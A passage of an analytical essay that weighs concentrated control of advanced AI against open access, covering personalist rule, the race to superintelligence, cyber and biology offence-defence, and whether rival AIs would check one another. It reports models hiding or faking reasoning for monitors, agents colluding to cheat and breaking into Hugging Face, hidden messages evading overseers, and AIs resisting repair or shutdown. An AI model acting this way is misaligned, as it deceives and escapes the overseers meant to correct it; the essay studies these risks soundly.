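The AI would also influence what its owner believes. An adviser that kept pointing out contradictions in the ruler's beliefs would lead him to different conclusions than one that recommended a particular religion, and in either case he might think he had reached them by himself. Supporters of concentrated control expect the AI to give honest advice unless he asks for flattery. But in April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter users excessively.

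The weakest part of the case for a sole ruler is the assumption that his goodwill would last. Most people are probably kind enough to give away things they wouldn't miss. But the ruler would have to stay kind for as long as he held power, even to his critics, and nobody could remove him if he changed. Hadshar adds that even a benevolent ruler could make his moral blind spots permanent, as the Victorians might have done with theirs. Everyone else would also lose any say in how they lived, and many people value having that say for its own sake.

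### Evidence from countries under personal rule

No ruler has ever had a superintelligence, but economists have studied how countries fare when one person holds most of the power. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares growth from 1960 to 2010 in democracies, personalist dictatorships (where an individual or small elite dominates) and institutionalised dictatorships (where a party or other body limits the leader). It controls for lasting differences between countries, and for earlier income because regimes often change after a slump.

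When dictatorships' economies grew more slowly than those of democracies, personalist dictatorships accounted for most of the difference. Growth in institutionalised dictatorships was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies. Some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict seems to explain the slower growth under personalist rule. But the result depends on how researchers measure personal rule, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, and some measures show no growth gap.

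Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* used data on more than 180 states, going back to 1789, and found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. It also found that single-party regimes grew faster than personalist ones. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individual leaders affect growth by studying 57 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed significantly after the deaths of autocrats, especially those without a legislature or parties to restrain them, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders.

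Together, these findings suggest that results under personal rule vary widely and are somewhat poor on average. They are weaker evidence about a ruler with superintelligence, because existing dictators fear coups and need investors, and both constraints would matter less in an automated economy. Growth is also a poor measure of how a government treats people, because a country can get richer while its police torture dissidents. The finding that institutions around a leader helped even in dictatorships may be more useful, because it is a reason to put several people and bodies in charge of any central project.

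### How long the harm could last

Although some regimes have outlived their founders, death has limited every dictator's power so far. More than a million prisoners, for example, left the Soviet labour camps within months of Stalin's death in 1953. Hadshar argues that AI could remove this limit by enforcing a dead leader's wishes indefinitely.

She also considers the more hopeful possibility that a permanent regime might be milder than an insecure one. Much repression serves to keep rulers in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to jail critics. But if the regime were not milder, its subjects would have no remedy.

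### One flaw in a single system

A single superintelligence would be dangerous even with an excellent owner, because a hidden flaw in its goals would affect everything it ran. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals on the same day. People were able to repair those computers, but a superintelligence with flawed goals might resist being repaired.

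Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that nobody detects. With one system, there is a 10% chance that a flaw affects the whole world. If the world is split equally among ten systems whose flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion. The average share of the world that depends on a flawed system is 10% in both cases.

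If each system has a 10% chance of being dangerously flawed, ten systems are much safer than one as long as the other nine can contain a flawed one. If one flawed system can defeat the others, a single system is safer, because the chance of disaster is 10% rather than 65%. The 65% figure assumes that flaws are independent, but real flaws would not be, because developers use similar methods and train models on one another's outputs.

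### The race to be the only holder

Trying to gain concentrated control is also dangerous, even before anyone achieves it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a US race to build superintelligence first would be self-defeating if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, which is the same assumption used to justify the race.

A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by letting its owner disable an enemy's missiles. China or Russia would then have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and to attack before the project was finished. Either country might choose a cyberattack or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. If superintelligence brought only gradual gains, rivals could keep up and would have less reason to attack, but there would also be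 no decisive advantage to race for.

A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of an AI able to defeat the armies of great powers. If it succeeded, the few people directing the AI would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and voters. Speed and secrecy would make both problems worse.

Katzke and Futerman therefore see a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose each of two states scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, its average scores are

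*4p* for holding back, and *3p + (1 − p)* for racing

Holding back is better if *p* is above one half, so inspections that build enough trust could end the race. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would always score higher, so each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Advocates of a race think winning is worth about 5. Katzke and Futerman think the risks of war, lost control and domestic tyranny bring its value below 4.

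They also expect that inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, because companies use the same kinds of chips and data centres to train their strongest models and to serve ordinary customers. If inspections can't raise *p*, two states that would both prefer to hold back may race anyway.

### Models that stay inside the companies

A milder form of exclusive access already exists. Citing more than two dozen sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. It also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

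According to Mills' sources, the companies have found these models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Researchers said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some sources favoured keeping the models inside the companies and selling products built with them in areas such as science and mathematics.

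Companies already use such models internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it and described training exploratory models of this kind as routine. It was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models.

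Because companies are withholding their strongest models, only a few of them can use the most powerful AI, which is one of the conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. These reports contain no evidence that anyone is planning to seize power, and the companies may have good reasons for withholding models, since releasing a system they cannot control would be reckless. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

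Giving outside auditors access to these models would reduce the secrecy without releasing the models to everyone. It would also let the auditors judge whether the company was withholding a model for safety or for its own advantage.

### Weighing abuse of power against attacks

A comparison of the two dangers has to include how bad each would be and how long it would last. Concentrated control is worse than open access if

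*q × A × Y > n × B × Z*

| Term | Meaning | What people know about it |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Extra chance that a controller seriously abuses its power, compared with open access | Unknown; past coups depended on human soldiers |
| *A* | Share of the value of everyone's lives that the abuse destroys each year | Has varied enormously between dictatorships |
| *Y* | Years the abuse lasts | Decades in the past; unknown if AI enforces it |
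| *n* | Extra successful attacks to expect under open access | Unknown, perhaps to within a factor of thousands |
| *B* | Share of the value of everyone's lives that one attack destroys each year | Depends on the weapon |
| *Z* | Years the harm from an attack lasts | A lifetime for the dead; permanent if nobody survives |

Here *q* and *n* are differences because neither arrangement eliminates the danger it is meant to prevent. A central authority might miss some attackers, and someone might use openly available AI to become a dictator.

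Suppose *q* is 10% and an abusive controller makes each year of everyone's life a fifth less valuable. If this lasts 50 years, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 50, or one year of life per person. An attack that kills 1% of people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years, causes an average loss of 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 years per person. So concentrated control is worth the risk only if it prevents more than 2.5 such attacks. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

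| How long the abuse lasts | Each attack kills 1% of people | Each attack kills 15% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5 attacks | 0.03 attacks |
| 50 years | 2.5 attacks | 0.17 attacks |
| 1,000 years | 50 attacks | 3.3 attacks |

Someone who expects a tyranny to end with the tyrant can therefore reasonably favour control to prevent even a small chance of a terrible pandemic, but to favour control while expecting the tyranny to last a thousand years, they would need to believe that open access would lead to several such pandemics. If an attack could kill everyone, though, its harm would also be permanent, so the length of a tyranny would no longer be a reason to accept the risk of an attack.

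The two sides of the formula also affect each other. A government could use a successful attack to justify emergency powers, so a larger *n* could raise the chance of tyranny under open access and make *q* smaller. Safeguards can reduce *q* too, without making attacks easier. Auditors can test whether a model would help with a coup, and count how many people must agree before anyone can retrain it. These checks could show which of two controllers is more dangerous, though they would not produce a reliable figure for *q*.

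## Misuse by individuals in cybersecurity and biology

How many attacks would succeed under open access depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with preventing an attack or repairing the damage. Zuckerberg expects wide access to AI to help defenders more. In the Anthropic post, Amodei wrote that it seemed at least as likely to him to help attackers more.

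### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the term "offense-defense balance" can refer to how tempting it is to attack, what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how difficult they are. These can move in different directions. For example, a hospital might face twice as many attacks as last year but lose less to each of them.

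Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, examined in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In cybersecurity, they found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find a share *p* of them, independently of each other. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed:

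*100 × p × (1 − p)*

The last column of the table gives the average number of usable flaws per computer if only 80% of computers have the fixes.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs the fixes | Usable flaws if 80% of computers have them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

If AI helps both attackers and defenders find bugs, software may become less safe before it becomes safer, and slow installation of patches could cancel most of the eventual gain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result also depends on whether defenders invest at all. A dentist's office with no security staff, for example, gains little from a better bug-finding tool because nobody there would run it.

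Attackers' AI can also make defensive AI less effective. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares the two sides by dividing the attacker's gain from an extra unit of AI by the defender's. If the ratio is below 1, defenders gain more. In the paper's model, attackers' AI raises the ratio by strengthening attacks and by making the defender's AI less effective. The second effect matters more when the defender relies more on AI.

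More investment does not eventually favour defence in every field. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. It warns that biotechnology may too, because even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

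### How access helps people who defend software

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and repair its flaws. This works only if people look for them. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in open-source encryption software that a large share of the world's websites relied on, had existed for about two years when researchers disclosed it in 2014.

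AI can do much of the work of finding software flaws. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which ended in August 2025, the entrants' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser within two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and fixed most of the 22 in its next release.

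These examples show what AI does for skilled defenders, but Mozilla did not need everyone else to have the same model. Zuckerberg has a better argument about what he calls the long tail of systems, the many small websites and company networks that no expert will ever examine. Their owners need the tools because no one else is likely to repair these systems.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-known case of a defender who needed an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in. Its security team then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried closed models, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The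 models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Beijing-based Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Zuckerberg cites this as a case of using open models to patch vulnerabilities. That overstates it a little, since Hugging Face describes using GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack. Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The developer of a closed model could approve known investigators in advance so that its filters don't block their work. But a company would have to apply before it knew it needed help, and would still have to send sensitive logs to another firm during an emergency.

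### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers use cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, together with programs that security professionals developed to test their clients' defences. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

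Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 machines. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers.

Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that dozens of groups of attackers increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and that older open models such as China's DeepSeek work well enough for many of them. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a hacker gave an agent very basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

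Both sides of the dispute can cite the attack on the Argentine organisation. Restricting the next model would not have protected it, because the attackers already have what they need, but they have it because developers released models that nobody can take back.

Japan has published some of the most detailed figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. From April to June, the regulator had received fewer than 200 reports a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

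The breaches that companies reported between April and mid-October exposed the data of about 260 million people. This total is twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once. It excludes breaches at financial and telecommunications firms, so the true scale could be larger. *Double Trouble* links many of the attacks to AI tools, but neither article gives a number. Companies report a breach when they discover it, which may be well after it happened, but delayed reports alone can't easily explain a fivefold jump in a few weeks.

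On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) noted that the agency did not name the victims or the attackers. The FBI also gave no figures, so its warning supports the British and Japanese reports but adds little to their estimate of the scale.

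Some of this misuse may come from states rather than individuals. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that US officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China in several recent break-ins at federal agencies, although the agencies have not confirmed this and China denies it. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has also seen Russian hackers retrain open models for their own purposes rather than build models from scratch. A rule that kept the best models from the public would do little to stop a government that can train its own, but a government that can't would no longer have those models to retrain.

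Developers of closed models can detect some misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that about two thirds of them had used its models for offensive tools such as malware. That count leaves out any misuse Anthropic did not detect, and banned users can quickly switch to an open-weight model run on their own computers, where no developer can ban them.

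### What the strongest models can do

The attacks in the autumn of 2026 mostly involved models well behind the frontier. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for stronger models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research systems without human help.

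| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

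Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was watching the network and responding. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, but did not give them any passwords. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most companies use. But AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results.

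The absence of defenders may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was therefore much better at breaking in but hardly better at staying unnoticed, which is good news for organisations that have someone monitoring their systems.

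The low cost is worrying even if real networks are much harder to break into. If an attack like the one in the simulation worked on only one real network in a hundred, at $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $17,000, which a criminal could recover from a single modest ransom.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Until then, an attacker who wants this level of skill generally has to get past a developer's safeguards. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to trick into misuse than its predecessor, and that the company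 can make the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk.

### The time it takes to install a fix

In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupt about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. The fix was not enough to prevent this because so many organisations had not installed it.

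Releasing a fix can increase the danger to organisations that delay installing it, since attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Suppose attackers need five days to do this and an organisation takes 30 days to install the fix, leaving it exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to an hour, the exposure grows to almost 30 days, but if the organisation also installs the fix within an hour or two, there is hardly any exposure. The defender's delay therefore matters much more than the attacker's speed. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours.

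*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) supports this with a mathematical model in which a defender chooses its investments and an attacker then responds. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to put all its extra money into faster response and repair rather than finding more flaws. Attackers then control the system for an expected 0.30 units of time, compared with 0.79 when the defender can only invest in finding flaws, and the total cost is 4.10 instead of 6.57.

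Software is hard to repair quickly for reasons that better AI does not remove. A hospital cannot restart a scanner during an operation, and a factory may run on software whose maker went out of business. An untested update can also cause damage. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes the November outages at Microsoft, banks and American air traffic control partly to organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI threats.

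Attackers do not have to worry about breaking things, so they can use AI agents more freely than defenders can. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls this an "inconvenient truth". He thinks automated defence might struggle to keep up unless organisations take a different approach, such as automating the safest tasks first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The agency had already warned in 2025, in *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, of a growing gap between organisations that can keep pace with AI threats and those that can't.

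Yet the NCSC also says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that none of the weaknesses were new. Many were not software flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers mostly relied on weaknesses such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. They also generate a lot of detectable activity, which helps defenders who are monitoring their systems.

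This is encouraging about how well defences can work, but less so about whether organisations will adopt them. Organisations have known for decades that they should change default passwords. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told ITPro that people had "got away with doing tech on the cheap". Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the dry brush that makes fires dangerous.

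Joyce's comparison fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, in which a bad period comes before a better one. Zuckerberg's prediction that AI will eventually make most code verifiably secure is also plausible, because AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of hard mathematical theorems. A computer-checked proof about a program can rule out whole classes of flaws, but it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a thief. So wide access will probably help defenders in the long run, but organisations that are slow to repair their systems will suffer much of the harm before then.

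### Quick attacks and slow defences in biology

Unlike a software flaw, a biological virus can't be fixed with a download. Amodei worries in the Anthropic post that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, as an example.

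The programme's history partly supports him. Moderna designed its vaccine within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, but the United States did not authorise a COVID-19 vaccine until December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A superintelligence might design a better vaccine, but design was already the quickest step.

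Zuckerberg's proposal to speed up the testing and approval of treatments therefore addresses the right problem. Suppose 1,000 people have a new virus when doctors first notice it, and infections double every ten days. If nothing slows the spread, about a million people will have caught it after 100 days and about a billion after 200. Delivering a vaccine in 100 days instead of 200 would be an enormous achievement, but about a million people would already have been infected.

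He also expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. This contradicts Amodei's claim that the materials may be widely available, though each may be right about different weapons. Controls on materials also have to keep up with AI. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that many got past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The software's makers patched it, much as a software company fixes a security flaw, before anyone was known to have exploited the weakness. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

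Zuckerberg is right that biological attacks have been rare. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which sickened 751 people but killed none. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks killed no one.

How much AI raises the risk of biological attacks depends on why they have been rare. If hardly anyone wants to start a plague, AI will not change much, but if people like Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted to and lacked the skill, AI might supply it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon have seldom wanted to use one, because those who spend years training as virologists usually have a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give that skill to people who want to use such a weapon but cannot make one now.

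### Trials with novices

Researchers can test part of this safely by giving novices harmless tasks to do with or without AI.

The organisation Active Site ran the most realistic of these trials from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with AI models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

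So few people completed the series that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers combined the results of the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models slightly hindered the novices, to 2.62.

Small improvements could also compound. Suppose a task has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If AI multiplies the chance at each step by 1.4, the chance of completing all five rises to about 1.3%, more than five times as high. Active Site saw no such increase, but most people who fail a step in a laboratory can try again, so a longer trial might give a different result.

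Models have helped novices much more on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

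The contrast between the two trials suggests that handling cells and equipment is still a barrier. A beginner may know what should happen in a flask but not why nothing is growing in it. But models are also getting better at diagnosing such problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an OpenAI model from 2025 outperformed 94% of the experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

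According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. In a small two-day trial that year, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring such weapons. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

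Amodei's estimate may be too high for the models of that time, because Active Site's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, and planning on paper is easier than lab work. His company also has a commercial interest in the view that powerful models need a responsible seller. But all of these results come from models that were more than a year old by December 2026, and a model that can do original security research may help a novice more than those models did.

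The safeguards are fairly cheap. Amodei reported that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. However, users can switch such filters off on an open-weight model, and the international report found safeguards on only 3% of the 375 specialised biology tools it covered.

### Repair, motive and reversibility

Cybersecurity and biology differ in who can fix problems. Millions of companies and households have to fix their own computers, so giving all of them capable AI adds millions of defenders. Vaccines and outbreak control depend on a much smaller number of laboratories, manufacturers and health agencies. Giving everyone advanced AI help with virology would add few defenders, because most people who could use it for defense could get it through their institutions. It would still matter to a talented researcher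 in a poor country whose university had not been approved for access.

Cybersecurity and biology also differ in how many people want to attack. Cybercrime makes money, so cheaper attacks bring more of them. TechRadar reported that when one American company tried to pay its attackers, they replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Mass killing offers no such income and probably tempts very few people. But one pandemic may do more harm than a thousand ransom demands, so a small number of attackers is reassuring only if nearly all of them fail.

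Much of the damage from a cyberattack is reversible, though nobody can make stolen medical records private again, and a patient may die while a hospital's systems are down. A contagious virus keeps spreading after the attacker is in prison, and later discoveries can't help the people it has already killed.

This affects how much people can learn from each field before it is too late. Within weeks of the rise in cyberattacks, the NCSC knew which weaknesses the attackers were using and could tell everyone how to fix them. If AI had made those attacks far more destructive than expected, governments could still have changed course in time to protect most potential victims. In biology, years without an attack might mean the danger is small, or only that the first capable attacker has not yet tried. Trials with novices are one of the few ways to find out which.

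## Whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check

An AI can also do harm that nobody asked for, and Zuckerberg's answer to this is the same as his answer to human misuse. In his essay for Meta, he says he wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents with different goals, which would "check and compete with each other" as firms do in a market. For example, if one agent started moving its owner's savings without permission, the bank's agent might notice and block the transfer. He thinks these checks would work even better if several developers trained models with different values.

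Platformer objects that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when it is unclear whether anyone can control the systems. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something far more capable, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

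Zuckerberg could reply that a balance of power does not need perfect control, just as a town with a good police force does not need every resident to be honest. But mutual checking among AIs depends on four assumptions:

1. The AIs' failures are mostly independent, so they do not all go wrong in the same way.
2. The AIs do not cooperate against people.
3. The AIs doing the checking are about as capable as the one that has gone wrong.
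4. When AIs disagree, people can tell which one is right.

### Faults that many agents share

If most AI agents ran on a handful of models, a flaw in one model would affect every agent that used it, so even billions of agents would provide few independent checks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think agents are likely to depend on so few models because few companies can afford to train a leading one. Models from different companies can share flaws too, since developers use much of the same training data and sometimes train on other models' outputs.

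Suppose an AI hides a flaw in the software that controls a dam, and each AI inspector has a 20% chance of missing it. If the inspectors' mistakes are independent, the chance that five of them all miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the flaw falls in a blind spot that all the inspectors share. The chance that *n* inspectors all miss it is then

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ*

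where 0.158 is each inspector's chance of missing a flaw outside the shared blind spot.

| Inspectors | Chance that all miss the flaw if mistakes are independent | Chance with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

If all the inspectors share a blind spot, increasing their number from five to a thousand achieves almost nothing. Adding one inspector without the blind spot would help much more.

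Models from different developers behave differently in some ways. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of AI agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. These models are old, and a difference in cooperativeness does not prove that they have different blind spots, but it suggests that using several developers' models adds some variety.

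Zuckerberg wants several developers with different values, which would increase that variety, but he also wants the law to protect distillation, which might reduce it by making models more alike. Chan and Ortutay quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who supports open-source AI but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. Having everyone use one company's systems would be bad for safety as well as for competition, because a billion copies of an open model can all have the same flaw.

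### Whether AIs would cooperate against people

Even AIs with different flaws might work together against people. The technology researcher K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that designers can make such collusion very difficult. In his preferred arrangement, some AIs propose plans and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, and specialised AIs carry it out while other AIs supervise them. People would not have to trust any single AI, because one honest critic could expose a deception by the rest.

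*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The conditions apply to systems that people design for a particular job. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how an open market of personal agents would compare.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | In a market of personal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are few | There are many | Many agents, but few models |
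| Similarity | They have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals | Different users, but often the same model |
| Communication | Any AI can contact any other | Information flows only through narrow channels | Fairly free, because agents have to deal with one another |
| Decisions | They decide repeatedly and see what others do | They decide once and see little | Mostly repeated |
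| Refusals | The plot can survive some refusals | One refusal ruins the plot | Depends on the plot |

Drexler's argument therefore supports a carefully designed team of AIs much better than it supports giving everyone an agent and letting the agents compete.

Critics doubt that even a careful design would make rival AIs keep one another in check. They argue that if twenty superintelligences could all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to outwit them. Two AIs with completely unrelated goals might both rather take over the world and divide it than let people switch them off. They might be able to cooperate without communicating if each could predict what the other would do.

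But each AI would also have a reason to betray the plot. If people shut down the deceivers and kept the AI that exposed them, each would benefit from being the first to talk. The weaker plotters would also have to worry that the strongest would later turn on them. If each of twenty AIs independently had a 10% chance of giving the plot away, it would have only a 12% chance of staying secret. Twenty copies of the same model would be more likely to all talk or all keep quiet, so a lack of variety makes collusion easier and faults harder to find.

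Some evidence suggests that competing programs can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusted their prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They think the programs probably learned to keep prices high. These programs were simple and drivers only lost some money, but the rivals did not restrain one another, because they gained more by cooperating at their customers' expense.

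People could monitor what AIs write to one another, but AIs may be able to hide messages in ordinary text. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Both the senders and the overseers have improved greatly since then, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

### The Hugging Face incident

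The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents cooperating in ways nobody intended. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. It meant each agent to work on its task alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the tasks they discussed were ones no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents began looking together for ways to cheat.

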